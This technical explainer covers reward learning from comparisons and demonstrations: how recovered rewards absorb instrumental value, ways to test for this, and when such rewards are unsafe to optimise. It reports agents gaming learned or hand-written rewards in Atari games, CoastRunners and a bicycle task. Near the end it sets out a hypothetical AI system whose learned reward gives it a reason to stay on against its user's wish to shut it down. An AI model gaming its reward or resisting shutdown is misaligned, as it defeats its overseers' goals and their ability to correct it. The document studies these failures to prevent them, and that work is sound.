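Knox and colleagues found that wrongly assuming that preferences reflect partial return does surprisingly little damage, and they suggest that this is why RLHF works as well as it does. Marklund and colleagues reject the suggestion that a reward containing instrumental value is merely a shaped reward. In their three-state example, even slightly conflating instrumental and terminal value leads to the worst possible behaviour.

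Part of the disagreement comes from what the learned reward depends on. When one-step clips share a starting state, outcomes are deterministic and beliefs are correct, a person who judges by regret makes the same choices as one who judges by bootstrapped return. Marklund and colleagues' learner attaches its reward to the state reached, so only the value function fits those choices. Knox and colleagues' learner can attach it to the state and action, so the advantage fits, but so does the advantage plus any offset for each state. The Q-value is one such function, and an agent that receives it as reward stays in the doorway.

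Comparing clips that start in different states can determine these offsets, and what the learner recovers then depends on how people judge the clips. If they judge by regret, the offsets reduce to a single constant and the learner gets the advantage. If they judge by bootstrapped return, it gets the Q-value from one-step clips. The delivery study somewhat supports regret, since the regret model did at least as well as the one that ignored the value of the first state. But the participants had been taught the rewards and had practised the task, and people judging an unfamiliar or much longer task may not compare each decision with the best alternative.

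The two groups also measured harm differently. Knox and colleagues averaged over many random grids, most of which had no harmful loop, while Marklund and colleagues built one environment to show how bad the outcome can be. The results are compatible, and Knox and colleagues themselves warn that, even with their repair, the learned function is often arbitrarily biased towards ending the task or avoiding its end.

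### Separate goals from beliefs

A learner can fit a reward and a value function at the same time. Marklund and Van Roy give conditions under which this works. They assume that some reward function expresses the person's preferences among unending futures, and that the person prefers one clip to another exactly when they prefer the future they imagine following from it. The person may imagine a poor policy and wrong dynamics, provided these stay the same from clip to clip and a clip's effect on the imagined future eventually fades.

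Their theorem states that some pair of functions, r and V, then explains every comparison through the bootstrapped return. In any such pair, r correctly expresses the person's preferences among complete futures. The proof subtracts from each reward the long-run average the person expects. Mistaken beliefs can distort V by any amount, but they affect r only through this average. The average is the same in every state, so subtracting it makes no difference in a task that never ends.

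Suppose someone has welded the corridor's door shut and the person comparing clips doesn't know. They still prefer fetching the key to waiting at A. A learner whose model includes the welded door, and which assumes the person's beliefs are correct, has to fit this preference by placing a reward somewhere along the key route. A learner that fits both a reward function and a value function can give K a high value and no reward.

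Comparisons between clips that end in the same state can distinguish these explanations. Suppose the agent fetches the key at A in one clip, and in another it already has the key and waits at K. Both clips end at K, so whatever the person expects to happen next cancels out. If the person is indifferent between the clips, fetching the key is worth no more in itself than waiting with it. Under the shaped reward, fetching would give 0.45 and waiting −0.05, so the person would prefer the first clip.

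The clips also need different starting states. Adding shaping with potential Φ to the reward and subtracting Φ from the value function changes a clip's score only by −Φ of its first state. If both clips in every pair start in the same state, this change cancels too, and even unlimited comparisons can't determine the instrumental value.

Marklund and Van Roy tested the approach on two simulated people who wanted a robot to reach one corner of a grid of 25 cells. One person believed that the robot could leave through a wall and reappear on the opposite side, so this person placed a high value on all four corners. From clips of length 3, the method recovered the same reward from both people. When the two clips in each comparison ended in different states, the method needed about 15,000 comparisons to reduce the typical error to a tenth of the reward's range. Learning was faster when all clips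 ended in the same state, and slower when the values were large compared with the rewards.

Marklund and Van Roy also worked out what happens when the learner assumes the wrong model. The table shows whether a learner that knows the true dynamics and has unlimited comparisons is guaranteed to learn a reward that leads to the policies the person wants.

| How the person judges | Learner assumes partial return | Learner assumes regret | Learner assumes bootstrapped return |
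|---|---|---|---|
| Partial return | yes | no | yes |
| Regret, correct beliefs | yes | yes | yes |
| Regret, wrong beliefs | no | no | no |
| Bootstrapped return | no | no | yes |

A learner that assumes people judge by bootstrapped return never does worse than one that makes one of the alternative assumptions. If people actually judge by partial return, it can set V to zero everywhere. A learner that assumes regret can fail in that case, because it interprets choices made without foresight as if people had considered what would happen later. In one example, leaving a good state brings a slightly higher immediate reward than staying but leads to a bad state. A person who counts only the rewards in one-step clips prefers the clip in which the agent leaves, so the learner that assumes regret concludes that leaving is the best decision.

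The result in the second row is weaker than it looks, because when people judge by regret, a learner that assumes bootstrapped return can explain every choice by using the advantage as the reward and zero as the value. That reward gives the right policy under the current dynamics, but it still contains instrumental value. No learner in the table is safe when people judge decisions by mistaken beliefs, so the theorem helps only if people judge clips by where they actually lead.

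### Change the question or the training

You can also try to change how people judge. Hatgis-Kessell, Knox and colleagues (2025) tried this in experiments on the delivery task, reported in *Influencing Humans to Conform to Preference Models for RLHF*. They aimed to change how people turned what they wanted into a choice between clips, without changing what they wanted.

In the first experiment, participants saw each clip's partial return or regret next to it but weren't told to use the number. Their choices became more consistent with whichever number they saw, and the rewards learned from those choices generally improved. The method isn't practical, though, because calculating the numbers requires the reward that the researcher is trying to learn.

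Next, Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues taught participants to calculate either partial return or regret and use it to choose. Both groups' choices then fitted the intended model better than an untrained group's did. But when participants moved to a new task with a spaceship and different rewards, only the partial-return training had a measurable effect. The researchers suspect that learning to judge by regret and then learning a new task was too tiring, and participants in the regret group did report more difficulty concentrating.

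Training people to count only what happens within a clip (its partial return) should keep expected outcomes out of their answers, which would help show what they value for its own sake. This approach calls for caution, though, because on the original task the rewards learned from people trained this way led to comparatively poor behaviour, even though their choices fitted the partial return model better. Changing only the wording of the question takes less effort than training, but it had a significant effect for only some models and settings.

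Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues also distinguish regret from a model they call change in expected return, which is the clip's partial return plus the value of its last state minus the value of its first. The two are identical when outcomes are certain. When outcomes depend on chance, regret measures how good the decision was and change in expected return measures how good the result was, so instructions to participants should specify which of these to judge.

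Some newer methods don't learn a reward. *SP3O* (2026) trains a policy directly from the comparisons, using a model of choice that falls between the partial-return and regret models and includes a version of the Q-function. No one can then mistake a learned reward for a list of what people want, but the policy is as hard to reuse in a changed environment as any copied policy.

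## Test a recovered reward for leaked value

A few checks can reveal leaked value in a finished reward function, even when the method that produced it is unknown. The quickest checks need only the reward and the dynamics, so it makes sense to run them first. Retraining an agent takes longer, and the most exact comparisons need the true reward, which is rarely available outside experiments.

The table applies four checks to six rewards from the corridor. A "recomputed" shaping term depends on the state the agent reaches, while a "stored" one is a fixed number for each state and action. The advantage and the Q-value are also stored.

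| Reward | States where the best immediate reward picks the demonstrator's action | Highest reward at A, K and D | Best loop, per step | True return from A with the cupboard empty |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| True reward | D | 0, 0, 1 | 0 | 0.729 |
| Shaped, recomputed | A, D | 0.45, −0.05, 0.5 | 0 | 0.729 |
| Shaped, stored | A, D | 0.45, −0.05, 0.5 | 0 | 0 |
| Key payment of 0.09 | A, D | 0.09, 0.09, 1 | 0.09 | 0.729 |
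| Advantage | A, K, D | 0, 0, 0 | −0.081 | 0 |
| Q-value | A, K, D | 0.81, 0.9, 1 | 0.9 | 0 |

The first two columns distinguish the true reward from the other five, but three rewards with leaked value match it in at least one of the last two columns.

### Act without planning

One test is to set γ to zero, so that the agent takes whichever action has the highest immediate reward, and compare its choices with the demonstrations. If the task's true reward comes late, a recovered reward without future value gives the agent no guidance until then. If the agent still reproduces a long plan, the recovered reward already includes future value. In the corridor, the true reward is 0 for every action at A and K, so an agent using it can only guess there. An agent using the advantage as its reward goes all the way to G.

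The test counts only decisions made well before the payoff and compares the result with random guessing. If the reward depends only on the state, the test scores each action by the reward of the state it leads to. Otherwise all the actions in a state would tie, and even a pure value function would pass.

The check depends on knowing that the payoff comes late. If a demonstrator enjoys every step of a walk, the true reward can guide an agent without planning. The check can also miss leakage with a negative sign. In the corridor, an observer who assumes a discount of 0.95 recovers −0.045 for fetching the key and −0.0405 for the other two actions at A. The agent therefore avoids the key, unlike the demonstrator, even though the reward still contains future value. For this reason, it helps to record where the reward separates actions that ought to tie, as well as where it picks the right one.

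Learning speed is a related clue. Knox and colleagues trained agents on 100 small tasks using Q-learning, a standard trial-and-error method. The agents learned faster from an estimated advantage than from the true reward.

### Look at the best action in each state

The next step is to list the highest reward available in each state. An exact advantage has a maximum of zero in every state, and the soft advantage has maxima close to zero. With a reward of 50 at the goal, the soft advantage's maxima in the corridor are −0.035 at A, −0.011 at K and −0.007 at D. An advantage learned from comparisons may have an unknown constant added, so a maximum that is the same in every state is as suspicious as a maximum of zero.

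Zeros in most states prove little, because a sparse true reward is also zero in most states. The states to check are those just before the payoff, such as D, where the maximum true reward is 1 and the maximum advantage is 0.

The recovered numbers are probably Q-values if the maximum in each state is about γ times the maximum in the next state on the demonstrator's route, as with 0.81, 0.9 and 1. Milder shaping produces neither pattern. The test can also give false alarms. If a demonstrator only wants to avoid fines and always has a free action available, the true reward has a maximum of zero in every state.

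### Search for loops that pay

If one round of a loop takes L steps and earns a total discounted reward of T, repeating it forever is worth T / (1 − γᴸ). The test compares this value with the best the agent can get by leaving. It detects the problem with the Q-values, which keep the agent waiting in the doorway.

When there is a discount, a loop with a positive total reward does not necessarily trap an agent. The reward of 0.09 for the key makes waiting at D worth 0.9, which is still less than the value of entering G. Harmless shaping can also produce positive loops. If K had a potential of −0.5, each wait there would earn 0.05, for a total value of 0.5, but leaving K would be worth 1.4. Knox and colleagues could rely on the sign of the total alone because their study of loops in learned advantages used tasks without a discount.

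When outcomes are random, an agent may never repeat the same sequence. Knox and colleagues suggest looking instead for the policy with the highest average reward in the long run.

Some loops should earn reward, such as staying at G in the version of the corridor that rewards it on every step. A loop is a bad sign when repeating it earns more than leaving under the recovered reward, but the demonstrator could have repeated it and left. The recovered reward is then inconsistent with the behaviour it was inferred from.

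The search should also cover loops that appear only when an action fails. The original corridor has no loop that includes fetching the key, but emptying the cupboard creates one, and the stored reward of 0.45 makes it worth 4.5. One way to find these loops is to make each action fail in turn, leaving the agent where it was. The test should leave out the action that earns the payoff, because even a correct reward gives credit for failed attempts if it is stored as "1 for trying to enter G".

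### Retrain an agent after changing the environment

The most direct test is to train a new agent on the recovered reward in an environment changed so that a suspected means no longer leads to what it did before, then score the agent's behaviour by the true reward. If the true reward is unknown, people can judge the behaviour instead.

Retrain in the original environment first. Gleave, Dennis and colleagues (2020), in *Quantifying Differences in Reward Functions*, learned rewards in a maze where an agent has to get round a wall to a goal. They trained new agents on those rewards both there and in a maze with the wall moved. These are the average true returns, where numbers closer to zero are better:

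| Source of the reward | Learner trained alongside the reward | New agent, original maze | New agent, changed maze |
|---|---|---|---|
| True reward | | −5.19 | −6.59 |
| Fitted to true reward labels | | −5.47 | −6.30 |
| Comparisons of clips | | −5.57 | −5.04 |
| AIRL, state-only | −5.43 | −27.3 | −22.7 |
| AIRL, state and action | −5.05 | −30.7 | −29.0 |

The AIRL learners did well, but new agents trained on the same rewards failed even in the original maze, so their poor scores in the changed maze are not evidence of leaked value. Gleave and colleagues think the rewards were reasonable only for the steps the AIRL learner took by the end of training, and a new agent takes different steps at first. Their state-only result also differs from that of Fu and colleagues, who had earlier succeeded in the same kind of maze, so a single training run of AIRL is weak evidence either way.

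Leaked value is a likely explanation when new agents succeed in the original environment and fail after the change. Testing only one change is rarely enough. The 0.09 reward for getting the key passes when the cupboard is empty, because an agent that never gets the key never receives the reward, but it fails when the passage behind the door is longer. The stored shaped reward passes when the door is welded shut but fails when the cupboard is empty.

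An average over several changes can hide such a failure, so the worst case is a better summary. Villin and colleagues use it as their measure of transfer. A reward can still fail under untested dynamics.

Retraining also makes it harder to tell whether the agent does badly because the reward is wrong or because training went wrong. And a recomputed shaping term passes whatever the change, because it never alters the best policy.

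### Remove the shaping and plot what is left

To find out what a reward pays for, you can look at it directly. Shaping makes this difficult by spreading rewards over many steps. Jenner and Gleave (2022), in *Preprocessing Reward Functions for Interpretability*, remove as much of it as they can before plotting. They search for the potential Φ that makes

r(s,a,s') + γΦ(s') − Φ(s)

as simple as possible. One measure of simplicity is the average size of the rewards, which favours a reward with few nonzero values. Another is how much the reward changes from one step to the next. The search needs only to evaluate the reward, so it works with any method's output.

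In a grid of 100 squares, Jenner and Gleave disguised a reward of 1 on a goal square in three ways, including with a random potential. The search recovered something close to the original each time. It helped much less with learned rewards in the same grid. Rewards learned from comparisons stayed noisy, though the goal was often easier to see, and those learned by AIRL remained far from the true reward. Since the search can remove any shaping, Jenner and Gleave conclude that these methods had learned something other than a shaped version of the true reward.

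Jenner and Gleave also simulated people who reward progress, by shaping the true reward with its own value function before generating comparisons. The task was to drive an underpowered car up a hill. Removing the shaping made the learned reward considerably simpler, and they think the remaining noise was probably real error.

The simplest reward is not always the true one. In the corridor, the absolute values of the true reward add up to 2, while those of the advantage add up to about 0.62, so a search for small rewards would move part of the goal's reward onto other steps. Jenner and Gleave recommend trying several measures of simplicity and showing the user every result.

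A plot of the cleaned reward alone can be misleading, so it helps to plot the original reward and the potential as well. If the search turns the corridor's shaped reward back into the true one, the potential it adds is −0.5 at K and D, which shows where the future value was. On the steps that are possible in the original corridor, a stored shaping term has the same values as a recomputed one, so a search over those steps removes both. The cleaned plot then shows only a reward for the goal, while the stored reward would still keep an agent at the empty cupboard.

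### Change the reward function's inputs

Some reward functions are neural networks that take images as input. Saliency maps show how strongly each pixel affects such a network's output. Michaud, Gleave and Russell (2020) used them in *Understanding Learned Reward Functions* to find out what these networks respond to. For larger images, they blurred one region at a time and recorded how the output changed. They then tested their guesses on handmade images.

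One network learned to reward an agent for reaching a goal block in a small grid. The saliency map suggested that it used only the image after the step, although the true rule depends on the images before and after. Michaud and colleagues guessed that the output depended on whether any goal block was still visible, because the agent covers the block when it arrives. When they removed the block, the output was close to 1, as if the agent had succeeded. When they added a second block and let the agent reach one of them, the output was close to 0. In the video game Seaquest, another network relied mainly on the score display.

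These networks were trained on the true reward of each step, which is the easiest possible training, and still learned the wrong rule. But a wrong rule doesn't always cause bad behaviour. In a grid with two goals, the first network's outputs were very inaccurate, yet agents trained on it did almost as well as agents trained on the true reward. Saliency maps show when an output will change, but not whether the change affects the best policy.

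You can test for leaked value by keeping the key in the image and changing what it leads to, for example by bricking up the door. If the reward for fetching the key disappears, it depended on where the key led. If the reward stays, either the demonstrator likes keys for their own sake or the network has stored the value the key had when it was useful, and no amount of probing can show which.

*Explaining Learned Reward Functions with Counterfactual Trajectories* (2024) applies the idea of changed inputs to whole trajectories instead of single steps. The alternative is to restrict the reward to a readable form, such as a decision tree, but according to the paper, this can make it perform worse.

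### Measure the distance to the true reward

Researchers who know the true reward can measure how far the recovered one is from it. Changes of scale and shaping produce large differences between rewards without affecting behaviour, so simply subtracting one from the other doesn't work. Three well-known distances therefore convert both rewards to a standard form before comparing them. Each distance can reveal only the leaks that its conversion doesn't discard.

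Gleave and colleagues introduced the first, EPIC (Equivalent-Policy Invariant Comparison). For a step from s to s', the standard form is

r(s,a,s') + γ × (average reward for leaving s') − (average reward for leaving s) − γ × (average reward of all steps)

The averages run over random actions and next states, including transitions the dynamics don't allow. EPIC then computes the correlation ρ between the two standardised rewards and converts it to a distance, √((1 − ρ)/2), which is 0 for equivalent rewards and 1 for opposite ones.

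We can check this in a corridor without the long way round, which leaves the states A, K, D and G. K and D again have a potential of 0.5, so the average potential is 0.25. For fetching the key, the shaping term contributes:

- the step itself: 0.45
- γ × the average for leaving K: 0.9 × (0.9 × 0.25 − 0.5) = −0.2475
- minus the average for leaving A: −0.9 × 0.25 = −0.225
- minus γ × the average of all steps: −0.9 × (0.9 × 0.25 − 0.25) = 0.0225

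The total is 0, so the recomputed shaping term does not affect the EPIC distance. If the reward is stored, the averages depend only on the actions. They are −0.05 for leaving K, 0.225 for leaving A and −0.025 overall. The total becomes 0.45 − 0.045 − 0.225 + 0.0225 = 0.2025, so the stored term does affect the EPIC distance. With all possible steps in this corridor weighted equally, the stored reward's distance from the true reward is about 0.26.

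Wulfe, Ellis and colleagues (2022) object in *Dynamics-Aware Comparison of Learned Reward Functions* that EPIC evaluates a learned reward on impossible steps, such as a robot teleporting across a room, where the reward's output is arbitrary. Their distance, DARD (Dynamics-Aware Reward Distance), uses the same four terms but draws next states from a model of the dynamics. Like EPIC, it ignores recomputed shaping. A stored shaping term has the same values as a recomputed one on possible steps, so DARD can detect it only through the last of the four terms. That term uses pairs of a state that can follow s and a state that can follow s', some of which are impossible steps. For fetching the key, DARD leaves about 0.10, half of what EPIC leaves, if we draw the actions in the last term independently.

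Skalse, Motwani and colleagues (2023), in *STARC*, define a family of distances, short for Standardised Reward Comparison. One version picks any fixed policy, computes its value function V from the reward being tested, and takes

average over next states of [r(s,a,s') + γV(s') − V(s)]

It then divides the result by its overall size and measures the distance between the two rewards. If the fixed policy is to wait forever, the corridor's shaped reward gives V(A) = 0 and V(K) = V(D) = −0.05 / (1 − 0.9) = −0.5. The standard form is then:

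- fetching the key: 0.45 + 0.9 × (−0.5) − 0 = 0
- opening the door: −0.05 + 0.9 × (−0.5) + 0.5 = 0
- entering the goal: 0.5 + 0 + 0.5 = 1

This equals the true reward, whether the shaping term is recomputed or stored. STARC distances calculated with the original dynamics therefore cannot reveal the stored leak. Skalse and colleagues prove that these distances are zero exactly when two rewards rank all policies the same way in the given environment, and these two rewards do so in the original corridor.

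The remedy is to calculate STARC with the dynamics of the environment where the reward will be used, as Skalse and colleagues suggest for a reward tested in a new environment. When the cupboard is empty, fetching leaves the agent at A, so the standardised reward for fetching is 0.45 + 0.9 × 0 − 0 = 0.45. Over the states the agent can still reach, the recovered reward is about 0.42 from the true reward, on a scale from 0 to 2. An agent trained on the recovered reward never reaches the goal, even though this distance is well below the 1.4 or so that typically separates two unrelated rewards.

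| Distance | Shaping recomputed from the next state | Shaping stored for each state and action |
|---|---|---|
| Correlation without a standard form | detects it | detects it |
| EPIC | ignores it | detects it |
| DARD | ignores it | detects it, through one term |
| STARC, original dynamics | ignores it | ignores it |
| STARC, new dynamics | ignores it | detects it unless it is also shaping there |

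A distance of zero therefore never shows that a reward is free of leaked value. Recomputed shaping can be found by comparing the plain correlation distance with a standardised one, such as EPIC. In a simulation where an agent had to avoid bouncing balls, Wulfe and colleagues found that a shaped version of the true reward had a plain distance of 0.64 from the original and an EPIC distance of 0. A gap like that means the reward is safe to optimise but misleading as a list of what someone wants.

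### What the distances miss in practice

All three depend on which steps they sample. Gleave and colleagues built a reward, Mirage, that matched the true one except near a distant point in the maze, where it was higher than at the goal. With steps from a randomly acting agent, its EPIC distance from the true reward was only 0.017, although agents trained on it failed. The distance rose to 0.397 when the sample also included an expert's steps, because the mixture covered more of the maze. Sampling only from demonstrations would be the worst choice, since the expert almost never went near that distant point.

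EPIC can misjudge learned rewards because it evaluates them on impossible steps. Wulfe and colleagues compared two learned rewards in a simulated robot arm task. Agents trained on the one fitted to labelled rewards earned a true return of 82.3, while agents trained on the one learned from comparisons earned 32.8. EPIC measured a slightly smaller distance from the true reward for the worse one (0.165 against 0.182), whereas DARD ranked them correctly. However, DARD works poorly when neighbouring steps have nearly the same reward, as in robot tasks with very short time steps, because small errors then dominate.

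Skalse and colleagues tested how well the distances predict the loss from optimising the wrong reward, using 49,152 pairs of rewards in small random environments. The correlation was 0.778 for EPIC, 0.782 for DARD and 0.856 for STARC. They compared both rewards in each pair in a single environment, so these figures don't show which distance best predicts failure after a change of dynamics. STARC estimates can also be far too large in continuous tasks. In another robot arm task, the estimated distance between the true reward and a shaped version of it was about 0.9, though the correct value was 0. The ranking of the rewards was still right, so the estimates are more useful for comparing candidates than for deciding whether a single candidate passes.

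SRRD (Sparsity Resilient Reward Distance) is a more recent distance meant for data that cover few of the possible steps. *Reward Distance Comparisons Under Transition Sparsity* (Nyanhongo, Henrique and Santos, 2025) gives the example of a grid with 100 squares. EPIC's averages cover at least 10,000 combinations of start and end squares, but an agent that moves one square at a time can produce fewer than 400 different steps. If the start and end squares in the sample have different average potentials, some shaping remains in EPIC's standard form and looks like a real difference. SRRD adds more averages to cancel the remaining shaping. Nyanhongo and colleagues object to STARC because finding value functions can take nearly as much computation as training a policy, which these distances were supposed to avoid.

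Outside experiments, there is usually no true reward to compare with. Gleave and colleagues suggest grouping similar rewards learned by different methods and trusting the larger groups. That is risky here, because different methods can produce similar rewards when they share an error. For example, several runs of unrestricted AIRL on the same demonstrations would all return the soft advantage.

A more informative test is to recover a reward separately from the same demonstrator in two environments and measure the EPIC distance between the two rewards. Stored future value depends on the dynamics, so it generally differs between the two recovered rewards, while a reward for the goal itself stays the same. A large distance could also come from noise, which can be checked by splitting the demonstrations from one environment in half, recovering a reward from each half, and measuring the distance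 between those two.

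## Judge whether a reward with leaked value is safe to optimise

Whether leaked value matters depends on what you use the reward for. It is often harmless if you only want to predict or copy behaviour in the original environment. If you train a new agent on the reward, the leaked value can lead that agent to take the worst available action. If you want to know what someone cares about for its own sake, leaked value makes the answer wrong even when every prediction is correct.

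### Predicting behaviour in the same environment

A reward that fits the demonstrations predicts them, as long as you plan with the dynamics and discount you assumed when fitting it. *Massively Scalable Inverse Reinforcement Learning in Google Maps* (Barnes et al., 2023) is a very large example. In its model, a state is a road segment and an action is a turn onto the next one. Destinations differ between trips, but the rewards are the same for all of them. Barnes and colleagues chose not to learn Q-values or a value function, because those depend on the destination and would need separate numbers for each one.

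The rewards can still contain shaping. Suppose we raise the reward of every turn onto one road segment by 5 and lower the reward of every turn off it by 5. The changes cancel on any route that passes through the segment, since the model has no discount. Routes that start on the segment all lose 5, and routes that end there all gain 5. The best route between any two places stays the same, so the change doesn't harm the recommendations.

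Their method also avoids the leakage that a short planning horizon causes. It models drivers' choices as noisy for a set number of steps (ten worked best), then assumes they take the best remaining route. An earlier method by MacGlashan and Littman ignored rewards beyond its horizon, so the rewards it recovers for steps along the way can include the value of reaching the destination.

On trips from dates outside the training data, the model's best route exactly matched the driver's 49.6 percent of the time, compared with 42.8 percent for routes chosen using travel times and hand-tuned penalties. This is the right kind of test for recommending routes on the same roads, and leaked value that doesn't change the best route cannot affect the result.

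The same rewards are less reliable as a description of drivers. Barnes and colleagues acknowledge that some of them do not reflect travellers' real preferences. In Nottingham, the map wrongly marked a popular road as private because it had a gate, although the gate was never closed. The model learned a large positive reward for the gated segment, which offset the resulting penalty but does not show that drivers like gates. This reward corrects a data error and is not instrumental value, but it similarly depends on the environment it was learned in. If someone fixed the map and kept the old reward, the planner would favour that road more than drivers do.

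### An agent that stops at the means

The most worrying result about optimising such rewards comes from a small example by Marklund and colleagues. It has three states:

- a common state, with a reward of 0
- a means, with a reward of −1
- an end, with a reward of M

In the common state and at the means, the agent can stay or try to move on. Trying to move on from the common state leads to the means with a small probability ε. Moving on from the means always leads to the end, and from there the agent always returns to the common state. The task never finishes, and the agent aims to maximise its average reward per step.

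Suppose M is 20 and ε is 1/15. The best policy is to always move on. A full cycle then takes 17 steps on average, with 15 in the common state, one at the means and one at the end. The cycle earns 20 − 1 = 19, so the average reward is 19/17, or about 1.12, per step. The worst policy is to move to the means and stay there forever, which averages −1 per step.

Now suppose a recovered reward is correct except that it gives x at the means. A full cycle then earns M + x over 1/ε + 2 steps, while staying at the means earns x on every step. Staying is better when

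x × (1/ε + 2) > M + x, which simplifies to x > εM / (1 + ε)

With these numbers the threshold is 20/16 = 1.25. A reward of 1.3 at the means is above this threshold, so an agent that optimises it will stop there and never reach the end, even though the end still has a reward of 20. If ε falls to 1/30, each cycle takes longer and the threshold drops to 0.645.

The faulty reward function rewards the agent for every step it spends at the means. Potential-based shaping wouldn't cause this problem, because it gives no extra reward for staying.

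### How little conflation is enough

The formal result concerns conflated rewards, which add the true reward, weighted by 1 − β, to the value function, weighted by β. This task has no discount, so a state's value is the sum of all future rewards, each reduced by the best long-run average of 19/17. An agent at the means has skipped an average of 15 steps in the common state, each worth 19/17, so the means is worth 15 × 19/17 = 16.76 more than the common state. The end is worth 18.88 more than the common state.

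If we set the recovered reward of the common state to 0, different degrees of conflation give these results:

| β | Recovered reward at the means | Recovered reward at the end | Recovered average, full cycle | Recovered average, staying at the means | True average of the agent's choice |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | −1 | 20 | 1.12 | −1 | 1.12 |
| 0.1 | 0.78 | 19.89 | 1.22 | 0.78 | 1.12 |
| 0.2 | 2.55 | 19.78 | 1.31 | 2.55 | −1 |
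| 1 | 16.76 | 18.88 | 2.10 | 16.76 | −1 |

The agent behaves perfectly when β is below about 0.126 and follows the worst possible policy when β is above it. At ε = 1/30, this threshold falls to about 0.087.

By the theorem, for any minimum degree of conflation, however small, an agent that optimises the recovered reward will average −1 if M is large enough and ε is small enough. Both conditions are needed. With ε fixed at 1/15, raising M never brings the critical β below about 0.07, and with M fixed at 20, lowering ε never brings it below 0.05. A small enough leak is harmless for any particular M and ε.

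The proof's limits are cautious. For β = 0.1, it requires ε below 1/30 and M above 900, but the agent already fails at ε = 1/30 and M = 20. Conflation is complete when a learner has mistaken value for reward, as can happen with one-step comparisons. In that case, the agent fails even when the end is barely worth pursuing. At ε = 1/15, for example, it stops at the means whenever M is above about 1.08.

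### Which environments are sensitive

The theorem covers only this example. Marklund and colleagues expect the same failure in other environments that have two properties:

- some states have a high reward, but the agent cannot visit them often
- other states have a high value and the agent can visit them often, but their reward is well below average

In the example, the agent can spend at most 1/17 of its time at the end but almost all of it at the means.

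The original corridor has both properties, since the agent can enter G only once and can wait at D indefinitely. A key-holding bonus of more than 1 − γ per step keeps the agent in the doorway. That threshold is 0.1 at the usual discount of 0.9 but only 0.01 at 0.99, so a smaller bonus can mislead a more patient agent.

Even complete conflation is harmless if the agent can stay at G and collect 0.111 on every step, because G has the highest value of any state and the agent goes there. With the door welded shut, the agent still walks round to G, because that is worth 10.3 from A, compared with 8.9 for fetching the key and staying at K.

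Before optimising a suspect reward, you can therefore check whether the agent can collect reward for the means repeatedly, and whether it would have to stop doing so once it reached the end. If both are true, you can compare the total reward from repeating the means with the total from reaching the end, as in the calculations above.

### Cases from games

The observed cases are several years old and come mostly from games and simulations. Ibarz, Leike and colleagues (2018), in *Reward learning from human preferences and demonstrations in Atari*, learned rewards for nine video games from comparisons of short clips and from expert demonstrations. In one test, they stopped updating the reward models from successful runs and trained new agents on them from scratch. In Hero, Montezuma's Revenge and Private Eye, the agents learned to collect more and more predicted reward while their game scores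 collapsed.

In Montezuma's Revenge, the player has to climb a ladder to get a key. Marklund and colleagues describe the trained agent climbing to the top rung and staying there. In Private Eye, the agent moved left and right below a window where a suspect was hiding, instead of jumping up to catch him. It sometimes jumped and missed, which the researchers attribute to a separate error, a reward for almost catching the suspect.

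They and Van Roy (2025), in the lecture notes *Reward Learning*, read the ladder as a case of anticipated reward turning into reward, but the cause is less certain. Ibarz and colleagues took each frozen model from the best of several runs, and they had only one run per game with human annotators. The frozen models therefore probably came from runs with a simulated annotator, which compared clips by their game rewards without anticipating later reward. Ibarz and colleagues attribute the behaviour to imprecise timing. The clips lasted about 1.7 seconds, and a model that cannot locate the reward exactly within a clip may also reward the moments just before it. Under either explanation, the model rewarded a step on the way to the key, and the agent could repeat that step.

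The runs with human annotators give clearer evidence that people's judgements put instrumental value into a reward. Annotators were told to judge only the outcome visible in each clip, but in Pong and Breakout they cared more about hitting the ball than about scoring, and the agent sometimes let the ball drop because the restart offered an easy hit. In other games they preferred clips where the agent seemed to explore in a promising direction. The resulting rewards trapped the agent in repetitive, fruitless behaviour, which Ibarz and colleagues call "reward pits".

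Rewards that people write by hand can fail in the same way. OpenAI's *Faulty reward functions in the wild* (2016) describes an agent trained on the score of CoastRunners, a boat-racing game. Players are supposed to finish the race, but the score comes from hitting targets along the course. The agent found a lagoon where it circled and hit three targets each time they reappeared. It caught fire, crashed into other boats and went the wrong way, but still scored 20 percent more on average than human players. DeepMind (2020) classifies the reward for hitting targets as a shaping reward that changed the best policy because it was not potential-based.

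In an older example, an agent riding a bicycle circled instead of reaching its goal. In *Learning to Drive a Bicycle Using Reinforcement Learning and Shaping*, Randløv and Alstrøm (1998) had the agent learn both to balance and to reach a particular place, and they added an extra reward meant to help it get there.

Ibarz and colleagues found persistent exploitation of the reward model only when they froze it. When annotators kept comparing new clips during training, they could mark an exploit as bad soon after it appeared, although scores still dropped for a while in some runs. A recovered reward that you receive as a finished file is also frozen, so someone should watch the agent throughout training.

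### Two hypothetical cases

Marklund and colleagues also describe two hypothetical situations. In one, a company trains an AI therapist for obsessive-compulsive disorder on comparisons of therapy transcripts. Therapists often ask a patient to resist a compulsion for a minute, then for longer and longer. The learned reward might assign value to each short success. A cured patient leaves and brings no further reward, so the AI could collect the most reward by repeating the one-minute exercise forever. The company would presumably notice and correct this, but the AI might then repeat another intermediate step instead.

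The other hypothetical case concerns an AI system whose user wants it to shut down. A learned reward might give value to steps towards shutdown because they are a means to that end. A system that optimised this reward would have a reason to stay on and keep taking such steps. This incentive comes from the reward for approaching shutdown, whereas the usual argument is that staying on helps with almost any goal.

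### When paying for a means helps

Rewards for only the end goal can be very hard to learn from. Booth, Knox and colleagues report that experts therefore often replace them with denser rewards found by trial and error.

Singh, Lewis and Barto (2009), in *Where Do Rewards Come From?*, measured the benefit in a simulated world of 36 squares, with food in one corner and water in another. An agent gains one point of fitness for every step on which it is not hungry. Water adds no fitness, but a thirsty agent cannot eat. After a drink, it becomes thirsty again with probability 0.1 per step. The researchers tried 3,240 rewards based on hunger and thirst, and measured how much fitness the agents gained in a lifetime of 75,000 steps.

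The best reward gave these amounts:

| | Thirsty | Not thirsty |
|---|---|---|
| Hungry | −0.05 | −0.01 |
| Not hungry | 1.0 | 0.5 |

A hungry agent loses 0.04 more reward per step when it is also thirsty, although thirst matters only because it prevents eating. Every reward that beat the best fitness-only reward included such a penalty, but the useful range of penalties was narrow. Some rewards favoured not being thirsty so strongly that the agents drank far more and gained less fitness. The best reward avoids this because a hungry agent gets less than zero even when it is not thirsty, so staying by the water is never worthwhile.

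Human judgement about means also helped in one of the Atari games. In Beamrider, agents did better with human annotators than with a simulated one, and Ibarz and colleagues suspect the human annotators were unintentionally shaping the reward.

These benefits are compatible with the three-state example because they concern learning speed. Singh and colleagues compared learners with limited experience, whereas the theorem applies to an agent that has found the best policy for its reward. The benefits matter most early in training, and the harm may appear only once the agent is good enough to find the exploit. So a reward that worked well with a weak learner or a short training run needs testing again before you train a stronger agent on it or train for longer.

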